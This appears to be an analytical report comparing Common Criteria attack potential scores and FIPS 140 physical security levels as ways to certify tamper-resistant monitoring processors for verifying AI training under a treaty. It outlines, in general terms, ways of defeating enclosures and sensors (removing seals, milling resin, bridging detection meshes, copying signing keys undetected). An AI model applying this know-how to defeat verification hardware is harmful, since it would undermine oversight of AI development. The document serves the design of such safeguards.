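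| Factor | Level | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under an hour | 0 | 0 |
| | Up to a day | 1 | 2 |
| | Up to a week | 2 | 3 |
| | Up to a month | 3 | 4 |
| | Over a month | 5 | 7 |
| Expertise | Layman | 0 | 0 |
| | Proficient | 1 | 1 |
| | Expert | 2 | 3 |
| | Multiple experts | 5 | 6 |
| Knowledge of the device | Public | 0 | 0 |
| | Restricted | 2 | 2 |
| | Sensitive | 3 | 4 |
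| Device used | Non-functional (no final firmware) | 1 | 1 |
| | Functional (not usable in the real setting) | 2 | 2 |
| | Fully operational | 4 | 4 |
| Equipment | All levels | same as for smartcards | same as for smartcards |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited | 0 | 0 |
| | Easy (under an hour) | 1 | 1 |
| | Moderate (under a day) | 2 | 3 |
| | Difficult (a week or more) | 4 | 5 |

Time here means labor, with 180 hours to a month, and hours in which a machine runs unattended count for a third. The rating again includes the window of opportunity, which reflects the risk of detection, but its definitions don't cover attacks that need between a day and a week of access. The points for devices depend on how complete each device is. The laboratory multiplies these points by 1.5 for two devices, by 2 for three or four, by 4 for five to ten, and by 5 for more than ten.

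The pass mark for level 5 is 35, compared with 31 for smartcards:

| Strongest attackers the device resists | Smartcards | Security boxes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–15 | 0–13.5 |
| Basic | 16–20 | 14–15.5 |
| Enhanced-Basic | 21–24 | 16–24.5 |
| Moderate | 25–30 | 25–34.5 |
| High | 31 and above | 35 and above |

On this table the monitoring processor attack scores 35 before we count the devices used up in devising it, assuming the host state has unlimited access and exploitation takes one operational unit. The total is 40 if the attackers can practice on more than ten units without final firmware, 45 if they need functional units, and 55 if they need fully operational ones. All of these totals are rated High, but the judgment about which kind of practice unit the attackers need can change the score by 15 points, which could decide the result for an attack closer to the pass mark.

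Some tools also fall into different classes in the two tables. A high-end focused ion beam machine is classed as bespoke for smartcards, but the security-box document lists all such machines as specialized. The difference is 4 points if the attacker needs the machine in both phases.

ENISA's examples of attacks on enclosures and sensors include loosening a tamper-evident sticker with hot air without leaving a trace, drilling the head off a special screw, and milling away the resin that encases the electronics. ENISA warns evaluators not to underestimate "brain surgery", in which an attacker with a knife, a steady hand and plenty of time removes material and stops just short of the sensors. Solvents are riskier for the attacker because they may also dissolve the detection wire inside the resin and set off the alarm.

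Sensors also have weaknesses. An attacker can solder together the contacts of a switch that detects when the device is opened, cover a light sensor with black epoxy, or bridge some tracks of a detection mesh and drill through the gap. An attacker can easily cut the backup battery if it sits outside the enclosure, but the device may erase its memory very soon afterwards.

These attacks have no fixed scores, but ENISA gives evaluators "rating hints" about what makes an attack easier or harder. A sticker, for example, may come off with just a hairdryer or be very difficult to remove cleanly. ENISA has postponed its advice on rating software attacks to a later version. The main impacts it lists are all disclosures of the circuit layout, data or secret keys. These include the theft of a signing key, but not a host state feeding the unit false readings without taking the key.

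ENISA's *Minimum ITSEF requirements for security evaluations of Hardware devices with security boxes* (2023) requires a laboratory to have knowledge of chemistry, electronics, cryptography and operating systems, to own basic tools, and to have unlimited access to specialized ones. The laboratory may pass chip-level work to a smartcard laboratory if the certification body agrees, so two laboratories might evaluate one monitoring unit.

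### Criticism of the smartcard method, and why it persists

In *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform*, a May 2026 presentation, O'Donoghue (2026), who chairs GlobalPlatform's group of attack experts, says that the smartcard method is used in places "it was never intended to be used". Smartcards often share secret keys, run simple software and rarely receive updates, so the method concentrates on physical attacks. Phones and other connected devices usually have individual keys and regular updates, and their makers worry more about remote attacks.

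For verification hardware, the emphasis on physical attacks is an advantage, because the host state has physical possession of the device. O'Donoghue's complaint that the method does not really consider multi-part attacks is more serious. He describes an attack that combined four flaws to take control of the whole protected environment of Qualcomm phone chips. Each flaw on its own scores only 6 to 8 points for identification, since one expert with one phone and standard equipment could find and exploit it within a month.

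The method requires the laboratory to rate such a chain as one complete attack, factor by factor, because adding up the scores of the steps would count the same expert and tools several times. But the score hardly rises with the number of steps. If the four flaws took one expert up to four months altogether, the chain would score 11 for identification (5 for time, 5 for expertise and 1 for equipment).

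GlobalPlatform's glitch example has the same problem. Requiring two glitches on every chip instead of one raises the score from 20 to 23, or only to 21 if we apply the guide's own table correctly. The method therefore adds few points for layered protection, and the score may understate how hard it is to find several flaws that work together. O'Donoghue also lists AI agents as a new influence on how long it takes to find flaws, but neither EU table has an entry for them.

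The method persists partly because, as O'Donoghue concedes, there are few accepted alternatives. In December 2025, GlobalPlatform adopted the smartcard points unchanged, except that it dropped a few levels and the factor for special samples. It reserved the right to amend the points later. It wants laboratories to produce comparable results that other certification schemes will accept.

Agreeing on new values is also slow. Andrukiewicz and Krawiec (2025), in *The Proactive Face of Cybersecurity*, call a shared set of values "a non-trivial achievement". Their Polish laboratory had to show that its tests of a signing service were demanding enough for level 5, but it found no recognized catalogue of attacks on software at that level. It therefore used a French table, on which one test scored 29 points, above the threshold of 25. Eleven of those points came from the evaluators' access to closely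 guarded source code.

In *Assessing Security Levels & Functional Interoperability*, a presentation from the laboratory Applus+, Yuan (2025) defends the security-box table as "mature and effective" and recommends it for vehicle electronics. Yuan argues that shared criteria help customers decide which tests to pay for and make it easier to express the cost of an attack in dollars. Yuan rates a voltage glitch that makes a vehicle's control unit accept forged firmware at 28 points, or Moderate. The rating drops to Enhanced-Basic if the attackers can devise the attack within a month and a layman can repeat it. Yuan gives the total for this second case as 21, but the listed points add up to 24. The values for expertise also appear to come from the smartcard table. Neither discrepancy changes a rating, though 24 is one point short of Moderate.

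The method is becoming more established in European standards. *prEN 50764:2026* (iTeh, 2026), a draft standard for tamper-resistant chips, builds on the Moderate and High attack potential levels and on the smartcard guidance. It is meant to help manufacturers comply with the EU's cybersecurity rules for digital products. A separate table for AI verification hardware would have to compete with a method that laboratories, manufacturers and regulators already share.

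## What the FIPS 140 physical security levels certify

A FIPS 140 laboratory does conformance testing, which means it checks that a device has the required features and runs prescribed tests on them, whereas a Common Criteria laboratory searches for attacks and scores the effort they take. NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2001), known as FIPS 140-2, sets requirements in eleven areas, including user authentication and physical security, and a device can reach different levels in different areas. The physical security level matters most for verification hardware because the host state possesses the device.

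### The four levels

Each level adds requirements to the one below. Some requirements depend on whether the device is a single chip or a sealed unit with several chips inside.

| Level | All devices | Single chips | Sealed units with several chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade parts with a standard protective coating | Nothing further | Production-grade enclosure |
| 2 | Evidence of tampering | Opaque, tamper-evident coating or enclosure | Opaque enclosure, with seals or pick-resistant locks on any doors and covers |
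| 3 | Automatic erasure of keys when someone opens a door or cover; vents that block probes | Hard, opaque coating, or an enclosure that will probably wreck the chip if someone forces it | Hard resin around the circuits, or an enclosure that will probably wreck the device if someone forces it |
| 4 | Protection against abnormal voltage and temperature, or tests showing that they do not compromise security | Hard coating that will probably wreck the chip if someone pries it off or dissolves it | Sensors around the whole device that trigger the erasure of keys |

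The standard's term for this erasure is zeroization. It covers secret keys and any other data, such as passwords, that would compromise the device if an attacker read or changed them. In a monitoring processor, the most important item is the signing key, because an attacker who gets inside could use it to forge compliance certificates. The standard requires erasing only keys that are stored unencrypted.

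Levels 3 and 4 differ mainly in what triggers the erasure. At level 3, opening a door, removable cover or maintenance hatch triggers it, so an attacker who drills through a wall of the enclosure may not set it off. At level 4, the sensors must detect cutting, drilling, milling, grinding and dissolving anywhere on the enclosure. One common design wraps the electronics in a flexible sheet printed with a winding conductor, which a drill would break. The sensors must work for as long as the device holds readable keys, so in practice they need a battery in case someone unplugs the device.

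A single chip can reach level 4 without any such sensors. Its coating only has to be so hard to remove that the attempt would probably destroy the chip. A treaty that required only "level 4" would therefore allow either a sealed unit that detects intruders and erases its keys, or a chip whose protection depends on the attacker breaking it.

NIST's *Implementation Guidance for FIPS 140-2 and the Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2003, last updated October 2023) advises against keeping high-value keys in readable form in a level 3 device if its surroundings are unprotected. It says an owner can make up for a low level with "guards, guns, vaults and gates". Guards at a data center in the host state would not reassure an inspector, so the site counts as unprotected, and only level 4 is meant for such sites.

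### What the tester does

The test instructions for the current standard, FIPS 140-3, come from the international document ISO/IEC 24759, which NIST modifies through its SP 800-140 series. *FIPS 140-3 Derived Test Requirements (DTR)* (Schaffer, 2020) lists the changes. A laboratory may not answer a test requirement with a plain yes or no, but has to describe its method and tools and report what happened. The vendor bears the burden of proof for any design choice it has to justify.

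Under NIST's guidance for FIPS 140-2, the tester of a level 3 hard coating pushes an awl or similar hand tool into it with a "moderately aggressive" amount of force, tries to pry it away at its edges, and bends the device to see whether the coating cracks. The tester also attacks any air pockets left by the manufacturing process. The tester may not drill, mill, cut, burn, melt, grind or dissolve the coating, because those methods belong to level 4. A level 3 certificate for a coated device is therefore no evidence that the coating would withstand an ordinary drill. The test also excludes milling away the resin, which is one of ENISA's standard examples of an attack on a sealed device.

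Under FIPS 140-3, the tester repeats the hardness check at the lowest and highest temperatures at which the vendor expects people to use, store or ship the device. FIPS 140-2 let the laboratory test at room temperature if the vendor specified no temperatures, but the vendor then had to state that the result held only for that temperature.

FIPS 140 also covers abnormal temperatures and voltages, which can make a chip skip its own defenses. Under FIPS 140-2, a level 4 device had to have sensors that shut it down or erased its keys outside the normal range, or else pass a laboratory test showing that such conditions did no harm. The test ran from −100 to +200 °C and included reversed voltages. FIPS 140-3 extends the requirement to level 3, and Schaffer lists the laboratory test as an option for level 3 only. The temperature range is no longer fixed. The tester cools the device until it shuts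 down or erases its keys, then heats it until it does so again.

To test zeroization, the tester notes which keys the device holds, commands the device to erase them, and then tries to perform cryptographic operations with each one. The tester also checks that the erasure finishes before an attacker could get at the keys. These tests confirm that the erase function works, but not that an intruder would trigger it, which depends on the sensors.

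Much of this depends on the tester's skill. NIST's *Test Evidence Workstream*, part of a project to automate certification, leaves out physical security for now because of the nature of the tests. Its example is testing whether someone can remove a tamper-resistant sticker without leaving evidence. Two testers could easily get different results with the same sticker. A new certificate also may not always mean new physical tests, because in September 2025 NIST added guidance on reusing physical test evidence, according to its *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements* page.

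### Features instead of effort

*A Comparison of the Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (Snouffer, Lee and Oldehoeft, 2001) describes FIPS 140 as a specification of the security features required at each level. It also calls the laboratories' results a "security metric" for government buyers. But a level doesn't indicate how many weeks, experts or euros it would take to defeat the device, which is what an attack potential score is meant to measure.

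The levels are not entirely silent about effort, however. NIST's guidance for FIPS 140-2 describes the attack that a tester should have in mind:

| | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Moderately aggressive | Aggressive |
| Knowledge of the device | Prior access or basic knowledge | Prior access or advanced knowledge |
| Tools | Readily available | Specialized |
| Time | Moderate, not counting preparation | No restriction |
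| Value of the protected data in unprotected surroundings | Moderate | High |

At level 4 the guidance also describes the attack as "well-funded, organized and determined", which sounds like a state. These rows resemble the factors in the Common Criteria tables, but they are assumptions that guide the test, not measurements from it. NIST admits that a "moderate" attack time is subjective and depends on the attacker's skill. It also limits the promise for level 4 to "all physical attacks defined in the standard", but an attacker with unlimited time has no reason to use only those.

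The invented attack on a sealed monitoring processor, which scored 33 points on the general table, leads to opposite results under the two systems. The Common Criteria laboratory passes the device because the attack is so difficult. Under FIPS 140-2, the device should lose its level 4 rating after the discovery that someone can cut into the enclosure without triggering its sensors. The sensors must detect any cutting that gives access to the keys, however difficult it is.

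FIPS 140 is stricter in that respect. But the FIPS laboratory has to carry out the prescribed tests, while the Common Criteria laboratory has to look for unusual techniques that would beat the device's sensors. The device passes the FIPS tests if its sensors react to every cut the tester makes, and the tester may never try a technique that would have beaten them.

Snouffer and colleagues acknowledge that when NIST issued FIPS 140-2, it had no testable requirements for attacks that don't breach the enclosure, such as working out a key from a chip's power consumption. Vendors who had built in countermeasures only had to describe them. NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), which is FIPS 140-3, names the new requirements for such "non-invasive" attacks as its main change.

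### "A very high probability of being detected"

One sentence in FIPS 140-2 comes close to giving treaty designers the probability of detection they want. It states that penetrating a level 4 enclosure from any direction "has a very high probability of being detected", and that the device will then erase its keys immediately. NIST's guidance repeats the phrase but adds that the penetration may instead damage the device so badly that it stops working.

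NIST attaches no percentage to the phrase, although the same standard sets numerical limits for guessing passwords. A random guess must have less than a one in 1,000,000 chance of success, and all the guesses an attacker can make within a minute must together have less than a one in 100,000 chance. A vendor can calculate those odds from the password's length and the number of tries allowed, but only trials could show how often a sensor mesh will catch a skilled intruder.

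The laboratory would need to run many trials. If it made 29 independent attempts and the device detected every one, it could say with 95 percent confidence that the device detects at least 90 percent of such attempts. Raising that figure to 99 percent would take 299 attempts without a miss. Each attempt is likely to ruin an enclosure, and NIST's description of level 4 testing sets no minimum number of attempts.

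Even 299 attempts would only support a claim about attempts of that kind. A tester who drills at random spots learns how much of the enclosure the sensors cover, but a host state would first study several devices to find out where the conductors run, then drill between them. The words "from any direction" rule out an unprotected side, but we cannot infer from them how well the sensors perform against someone who knows where the conductors are.

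FIPS 140-2 lists the likely attackers as hackers, organized crime and economic competitors who mount "cost-effective attacks" on sensitive but unclassified data. FIPS 140-3 replaces organized crime with political activists. Neither list includes foreign governments. Both standards describe the main goal of an effective security system as making any attack cost more than the attacker could gain, which is hard when the gain is a secret frontier training run.

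The sentence comes from the overview, which introduces the levels in general terms. The formal requirement, further on, is that the sensors "shall detect tampering". It does not mention probability, so a laboratory checks whether the sensors respond and does not estimate how often they would. The overview also says that level 3 protections should have a "high probability" of detecting intruders. The two phrases rank the levels but do not show whether level 4 is slightly better or a hundred times better.

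The phrase does not appear in FIPS 140-3, which leaves the technical requirements to ISO/IEC 19790:2012. Whether the phrase still applies to a newer certificate depends on the wording of ISO/IEC 19790. In February 2025, ISO/IEC replaced the 2012 edition with one that updates the clause describing the levels, so a treaty that relied on the phrase would have to specify an edition.

### Who notices the intrusion

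Here, "detected" means that the device senses the intrusion and erases its keys. A treaty's detection probability depends instead on whether an inspector finds out.

FIPS 140-2 does not require a level 4 device to report an intrusion to anyone outside. NIST's guidance assumes that the operator will discover the attack from the traces it leaves. This makes sense in a bank, where the operator owns the keys and wants to know about thieves. Under an AI treaty, the operator would be the host state or a company on its territory. It would also be the attacker, so it would already know about the intrusion.

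Inspectors would instead notice that a monitoring processor had stopped signing certificates, and would need to work out why. A device that shuts down whenever its voltage or temperature leaves the normal range will sometimes shut down because of a power fault or a broken fan, and the host state could blame either one. If inspectors could examine the device, traces on the enclosure might show whether someone had tampered with it. Under FIPS 140-2, tamper detection and response "are not substitutes for tamper evidence", so a level 4 device should provide evidence as well.

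If the sensors miss the intrusion, the device keeps its key and the attacker can copy it. Certificates still arrive with valid signatures, so the only sign of the attack is any damage left on the enclosure. This is the worse failure for a treaty, and the phrase "very high probability" doesn't specify how likely it is.

### The move to FIPS 140-3

NIST approved FIPS 140-3 in March 2019 and scheduled the first tests under it for 18 months later. September 2026 was the deadline for organizations that still relied on devices certified under FIPS 140-2, according to *FIPS 140-3 Explained*, a guide from the security vendor SecureW2. NIST keeps a historical list of certificates for reference and tells government agencies not to use it when buying devices. A device is no easier to break after its certificate moves to that list, but its test results are old and a laboratory obtained them under the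 earlier rules.

It is less clear when the 2025 edition of ISO/IEC 19790 will take effect for FIPS certificates. FIPS 140-3 applies the latest edition of the international standard, while Schaffer's test requirements specify the 2012 edition. The timing matters somewhat for verification hardware because the new edition defines attestation and adds an annex on secure development, manufacturing and operation. Like both FIPS standards, the new edition warns that conformity does not ensure that a device is secure.

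Level 4 devices have existed since at least 2001, when Snouffer and colleagues reported that the list of more than 150 certified products included all four levels. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne still counted only four devices at level 4, all from IBM and Private Machines. If the physical security rating of NVIDIA's H100 is level 2, like its overall rating, the certificate covers an opaque, tamper-evident package, but the chip doesn't have to react when somebody opens it.

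## What kind of number an attack potential score is

At best, attack potential scores rank attacks by difficulty, and even that ranking can change with the scoring table. The laboratory gets a score by adding up points, but such a sum doesn't always measure difficulty in equal units. A device whose easiest known attack scores 34 is therefore not necessarily twice as hard to defeat as one whose easiest known attack scores 17.

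### Four kinds of scale

Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, divided scales into four kinds. Each kind contains more information than the one before it and allows fewer ways to change the numbers without losing that information.

| Scale | What the numbers tell us | Changes that lose no information | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Which things are the same | Any relabeling that keeps different things distinct | Numbers on football shirts |
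| Ordinal | Which of two things is greater | Any change that keeps the order | Hardness of minerals |
| Interval | How large the differences are | Multiplying by a positive constant, adding a constant | Temperature in Celsius |
| Ratio | How many times greater one thing is | Multiplying by a positive constant | Length |

The kind of scale determines which calculations make sense. A median requires only a scale that puts values in order, but a mean requires one with equal intervals. Stevens warned that means computed on an ordinal scale are wrong to the extent that the intervals are unequal.

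Detection probabilities have meaningful ratios, since a device with a probability of 0.8 catches violations twice as often as one with 0.4. The formula for combining layers of verification depends on these ratios. FIPS 140 levels are only ordinal, so NIST could rename levels 1 to 4 as 1, 5, 6 and 100 without giving buyers any more or less information.

To identify a scale's type, Stevens asked how its values could be changed without making it less useful. Suppose a certification body squared every attack potential score and pass mark. The pass mark for AVA_VAN level 5 would rise from 25 to 625, and every device would pass or fail as before. For certification, then, the total score only has to be ordinal.

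If the laboratory squared the points for each factor before adding them up, the ranking of some attacks would change. The method therefore treats the factor points as more than ranks, which raises the question of whether anything justifies doing so.

### Whether the points can be added

Critics can argue that the factor levels are only ranked categories, that experts chose the points by convention, and that adding the points assumes that factors such as time and knowledge trade off at a fixed rate. If all of this is true, a difference of ten points has no fixed meaning.

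Some of the levels are only ranked categories, while others are bands of a measurable quantity. The expertise levels are ranked categories, because no unit measures the gap between a layman and a proficient person or between a proficient person and an expert. Time, the number of devices and the price of equipment are measurable quantities that the laboratory sorts into bands. On the general table, the second, third and fourth months of work add three points each, and the fifth and sixth add two each. Within that range, the points for time are close to an interval scale.

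The smartcard table is not regular in this way. In the identification phase, the steps from an hour to a day, from a day to a week, and from a week to a month each add one point, but each multiplies the time by a different number.

The points are a matter of convention. The automotive security standard ISO/SAE 21434 includes an example table derived from the Common Criteria method, reproduced in *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026). The table gives the same points for expertise, knowledge, access and equipment, and its score bands also begin at 14, 20 and 25. But it gives 17 points for time to any attack that takes between one and six months, so two months of work scores 17 for a car part and 7 for a monitoring processor.

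*PSP Framework* (2023) objects that the automotive weights are fixed, so engineers cannot adapt them to vehicle networks. Breier and Hou describe the values as examples, so an organization may use others, but its totals would then not be comparable with totals based on the original values.

The tables also differ in how much weight they give one factor relative to another. On the general table, needing an expert instead of a layman adds 6 points, almost as many as two months of work. Needing an expert counts as much as working for more than a month in the identification phase of the smartcard table, but only as much as a week on the security-box table.

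Adding up points treats the trade-off between two factors as fixed, but the Common Criteria Maintenance Board writes that the factors can replace one another "in varying degrees". It also notes that attackers with less expertise can usually do less with equipment. A team of hardware specialists probably already has access to a well-equipped laboratory, so needing special tools doesn't make an attack much harder for them. The same need may put the attack out of reach for a lone amateur, but the tools add the same number of points in both cases.

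The critics are therefore mostly right. Ten extra points can mean that an attack takes three months instead of a day, or that it uses up at least 100 devices when access would otherwise be easy. A host state with thousands of monitoring processors might find the second obstacle much easier to overcome.

### Two attacks with the same score

Two invented attacks on a monitoring processor show what the total hides:

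| Factor | Attack A | Points | Attack B | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Two months | 7 | One week | 1 |
| Expertise | One expert | 6 | Multiple experts | 8 |
| Knowledge of the device | Public | 0 | Sensitive | 7 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited | 0 | Easy | 1 |
| Equipment | Specialized | 4 | Standard | 0 |
| **Total** | | **17** | | **17** |

Both attacks are rated Moderate, so either would make the device fail levels 4 and 5. But an attacker who already employs the experts and has the manufacturer's internal documents needs only a week for attack B and would find it far easier than attack A. A skilled engineer working alone could manage attack A but might never get the documents for attack B. The general table has 73 combinations of levels that add up to 17, including these two.

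The tie also disappears on other tables. If each attack uses up fewer than ten devices, the scores are:

| Table | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| General | 17 | 17 |
| Automotive example | 27 | 17 |
| Smartcards, identification phase only | 13 | 14 |

Attack A is much harder than attack B on the automotive table and slightly easier on the smartcard table. The tables are designed for different products, so neither result is a mistake. But which attack ranks as harder can depend on the choice of table, which is made before anyone examines the device.

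Some comparisons don't depend on the point values. Breier and Hou say that one attack "dominates" another if it can cause at least the same damage and does not need a higher level on any factor. The dominating attack will never score higher than the other, provided the table never gives fewer points to a higher level. In the earlier example of the forgotten test connector, using the connector required a lower level on all five factors than cutting into the enclosure. If both attacks expose the same signing key, the connector is the easier route whatever the point values are. Neither A nor B dominates the other, so we can rank them only by deciding how many points a week of work or a secret document is worth.

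Treaty designers would therefore learn more from the five factor levels than from the total, since the levels show whether an attack is rated difficult because it requires something the host state lacks or something it has plenty of.

### The case for the scores

Defenders of the method can reply that certification needs a pass mark that laboratories apply consistently, not a unit of difficulty. Consistency prevents a manufacturer from getting an easier result by choosing a different laboratory. Adding points also reflects the way attackers replace time with expertise or equipment. And the experts who maintain the specialized tables can compare the scores with real attacks and change values that produce absurd results.

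Even Stevens admitted that psychologists often averaged ordinal data and got useful results, which he called "a kind of pragmatic sanction". Some statisticians reject his rules altogether. Velleman and Wilkinson (1993), in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, argue that people who choose statistics by scale type overlook long-standing criticisms and decades of progress in data analysis. If they are right, we should judge attack potential scores by how well they work.

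This is a good defense of the pass mark. If experts agree that a known attack is too easy for level 5, they can check that it scores below 25 and adjust the table if it doesn't. But they learn little from the same check about how much harder an attack of 45 points is than one of 35, because both are well above the pass mark.

The fact that psychologists average ordinal test scores is a weak defense of using attack potential scores to estimate detection probability. Psychologists can check whether their averages predict anything, such as exam results. Nobody has a record of how often attacks of 25 or 35 points on verification hardware escaped notice, so a treaty designer can't check whether the scores predict detection.

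### The same problem in risk matrices

Risk managers have a similar dispute about risk matrices, grids that combine a rank for how likely an event is with a rank for how much damage it would do. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) discusses 24 problems with them and recommends fully quantitative methods instead. Two of these problems, range compression and risk inversion, also help explain the limits of attack potential scores.

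Range compression means that very different risks get the same rating. Attack potential scores have this problem at the top of the scale. The Beyond High band runs from 25 points to the maximum of 57, which is more than half of the scale, and a certificate at level 5 does not show where in that band the easiest known attack falls.

Risk inversion means that the smaller risk gets the higher rating. Suppose a matrix counts a probability below 50 percent as low and a loss below $50 million as low. It rates a risk "low" if both are low and "medium" if only one is. A 40 percent chance of losing $40 million is then rated low and a 60 percent chance of losing $5 million is rated medium, even though the first has an expected loss of $16 million and the second $3 million.

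Such errors are most common when one factor tends to fall as the other rises, as when likely accidents are mild and severe ones are rare. For some sets of risks with this pattern, a matrix can do worse than random guessing. Attackers create a similar pattern when they trade one factor for another, because their faster attacks then tend to need more expertise or inside knowledge. Many attacks will resemble A and B, scoring high on some factors and low on others, and the order of such attacks depends most on the choice of point values.

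The comparison is limited because we can check a risk matrix against a calculated expected loss, but there is no agreed "true difficulty" against which to check an attack potential score. Krisper's quantitative alternative would need probabilities or costs, which treaty designers lack for untested hardware.

### Whether raters agree

Even a perfect table would be of little use if evaluators disagreed about which level applies. Nobody appears to have published a study measuring whether independent evaluators give the same attack the same attack potential score. Breier and Hou leave measuring agreement between analysts to future work.

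The evidence on attack potential is indirect. Breier and Hou's *A supplier's perspective on threat analysis and risk assessment* (2022), a report on a car-parts supplier's experience, found that the method gives inconsistent results that often do not reflect reality. Analysts differed especially in how they understood the window of opportunity.

Breier and Hou's own example shows how much depends on the evaluator's assumptions. They scored four hardware attacks on car electronics, first for the inventors of the attack and then for followers with different access to the vehicle. Three of the four attacks changed rating. One of them, which uses an electromagnetic pulse to make a chip accept forged software, received every possible rating:

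| Attacker | Score | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| First attacker, unlimited access | 27 | Very low |
| Follower, unlimited access | 11 | High |
| Follower with a workshop's access | 15 | Medium |
| Follower who must not be noticed | 21 | Low |

These differences arise because scorers assumed different attackers, not because they scored carelessly. A treaty could remove some of them by specifying that the attacker is a host state with unlimited access and published instructions.

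Researchers have measured agreement between raters more directly for CVSS, a widely used score from 0 to 10 for the severity of software flaws. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2024) surveyed 196 people who use CVSS at work. Each participant scored four of eight flaws from short written descriptions. Participants disagreed substantially on all three of the rating factors that the researchers studied.

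One factor is whether a flaw affects anything beyond the component that contains it. The researchers tested this factor on five flaws, and for each one about 60 percent of participants answered one way and 40 percent the other. Agreement was below 0.1 on Finn's coefficient, where 1 means complete agreement.

Finn's coefficient assumes that the possible answers are equally spaced on a scale. For a flaw in Google Chrome, about 70 percent of participants said that the attack comes over the network and 30 percent said that it is local, which gave a coefficient of 0.33. For a flaw that lets attackers intercept a connection, the split was similar, with about 60 percent choosing "network" and nearly 30 percent "adjacent network", but the coefficient was 0.75. The second disagreement counted as smaller because "adjacent network" is one step from "network" on the CVSS list, while "local" is two.

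Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of the same flaws again, and 68 percent of them changed the severity rating of at least one. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43 percent) changed. Years of experience with CVSS made no difference to how well participants scored, but those who consulted the official documents did better.

We can't transfer these figures directly to attack potential. Wunder and colleagues deliberately chose factors that experts had called problematic, and their volunteers worked alone from brief descriptions. A CVSS rating typically takes about five minutes, whereas a Common Criteria laboratory may spend months with a device, consult example ratings, and defend its result to the certification body. The study still shows that professionals can use the same written definitions for years and disagree, so we would need separate evidence that attack potential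 scores are consistent.

Training may considerably improve agreement between raters. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a payment protocol for AI agents, eight people rated the severity of threats after practicing on two examples. Any two of them chose the same severity band about 92 percent of the time. This figure does not correct for agreement by chance, which can be high when there are only a few bands.

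*Enhancing Vulnerability Management in Cybersecurity Certification* (2026), by Malacario, Persia and Di Pietro of Italy's national cybersecurity agency, cites criticism that the Common Criteria method is too generic, abstract and subjective. The paper proposes making the method less subjective by calculating attack potential from published CVSS scores. This would save time, and everyone who started from the same CVSS score would get the same result. But it would not remove disagreements about what the CVSS score should be, and a newly built monitoring processor would have no published flaws and so no CVSS scores to start from.

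Treaty parties could instead ask several laboratories to score the same attack independently. In *A Test of Structured Threat Descriptions for Information Security Risk Assessments* (Karlzén, Bengtsson and Hallberg, 2018), 14 researchers at the Swedish Defence Research Agency rated the probability and severity of 23 threats. The reliability of a single rater's probability ratings was between 0.06 and 0.28, where 1 is perfect, while the reliability of the average of all 14 raters was between 0.46 and 0.85. Severity ratings were more reliable, both individually and when averaged. Breaking the threat descriptions into parts did not improve agreement overall, although it may have helped the three raters with the most expertise.

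Averaging the laboratories' total scores would again treat the points as equal units. The parties could instead take the median level for each factor, which requires only that the levels can be ranked, and publish how much the laboratories' ratings differed.

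## Resisting an attack and detecting one

A resistance grade describes how much effort it takes to defeat a device, while a treaty designer wants to know how likely a violation is to be detected. The designer can't infer that likelihood from the grade, because some hard attacks leave no trace and some easy ones expose the attacker immediately.

### Three quantities

Suppose a host state copies the signing key of a monitoring processor and uses it to hide a forbidden training run. Three different figures describe its chances:

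| Quantity | In this example | What could supply a figure |
|---|---|---|
| Effort of the defeat | The time, people and equipment needed to copy the key | An attack potential score |
| Chance that others notice the defeat | The chance that a sensor or an inspector reveals the tampering | Trials with real devices and inspectors |
| Detection probability | The chance that the other parties learn of the training run by any means | All layers of verification together |

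The last two quantities can differ in either direction. Inspectors may miss the tampering, but a power meter or an informant may still expose the training run. They may also find a dead sensor but accept the host state's explanation that a fan failed, and so notice the defeat but not the violation. A host state that trains its model in a hidden data center doesn't have to defeat any device. A formula can link the three quantities only if each has its own value.

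Effort and the chance that others notice the defeat are also independent of each other, so all four combinations are possible:

| | Others notice | Others do not notice |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to defeat** | Unplugging a network tap takes seconds, but its reports stop | A sticker comes off with a hairdryer and goes back on without a mark |
| **Hard to defeat** | Specialists need months to cut into an enclosure, and the next inspector sees the hole | The same specialists get in without triggering the sensors and repair the hole |

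The Common Criteria score depends mainly on how difficult an attack is, but a treaty depends more on whether inspectors can detect it. One hypothetical device has a key that a proficient attacker can read within a day using ordinary tools, but only by smashing a casing that nobody can replace. This attack scores about 4 points on the general table, so the device fails at every level. A second device's only known weakness is an attack that leaves no trace and scores 33, so the device passes level 5. If inspectors visit every week, a host state that fears exposure might prefer to attack the second device.

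FIPS 140-2's "very high probability of being detected" refers to the device sensing an intrusion, not to anyone else finding out, so it does not settle the matter either.

### Where the Common Criteria accounts for detection

The risk of getting caught affects the Common Criteria score only through the window of opportunity, and only at the two ends of that factor. "Unlimited" access means there is no risk, while "none" can mean that discovery is certain, as in the Common Criteria Maintenance Board's example of regular patrols. The levels in between depend on the days of access and the number of devices, not on the size of the risk.

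In the invented attack on the sealed monitoring processor, the "moderate" window of opportunity accounts for 4 of the 33 points. If the host state runs no risk of detection and has enough devices, the window adds nothing and the total is 29. If guards would certainly interrupt the work, the laboratory treats the attack as impossible. But if the guards might notice, the total is 33 whether their chance of noticing is 2 percent or 60 percent.

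The definition of "unlimited" also refers only to detection *during* access. The scale does not account for an inspector finding scratches a month later, which is the kind of detection tamper evidence is meant to allow.

The board allows the argument from patrols only for sites that the evaluators know about. It does not apply if attackers can reach the device over a network or if the device's future physical surroundings are unknown. Under a treaty the parties would know the site, but the host state might employ the patrols. No step of the evaluation measures how often patrols catch intruders. The Security Target contains an assumption about this, and the laboratory bases its score on that assumption.

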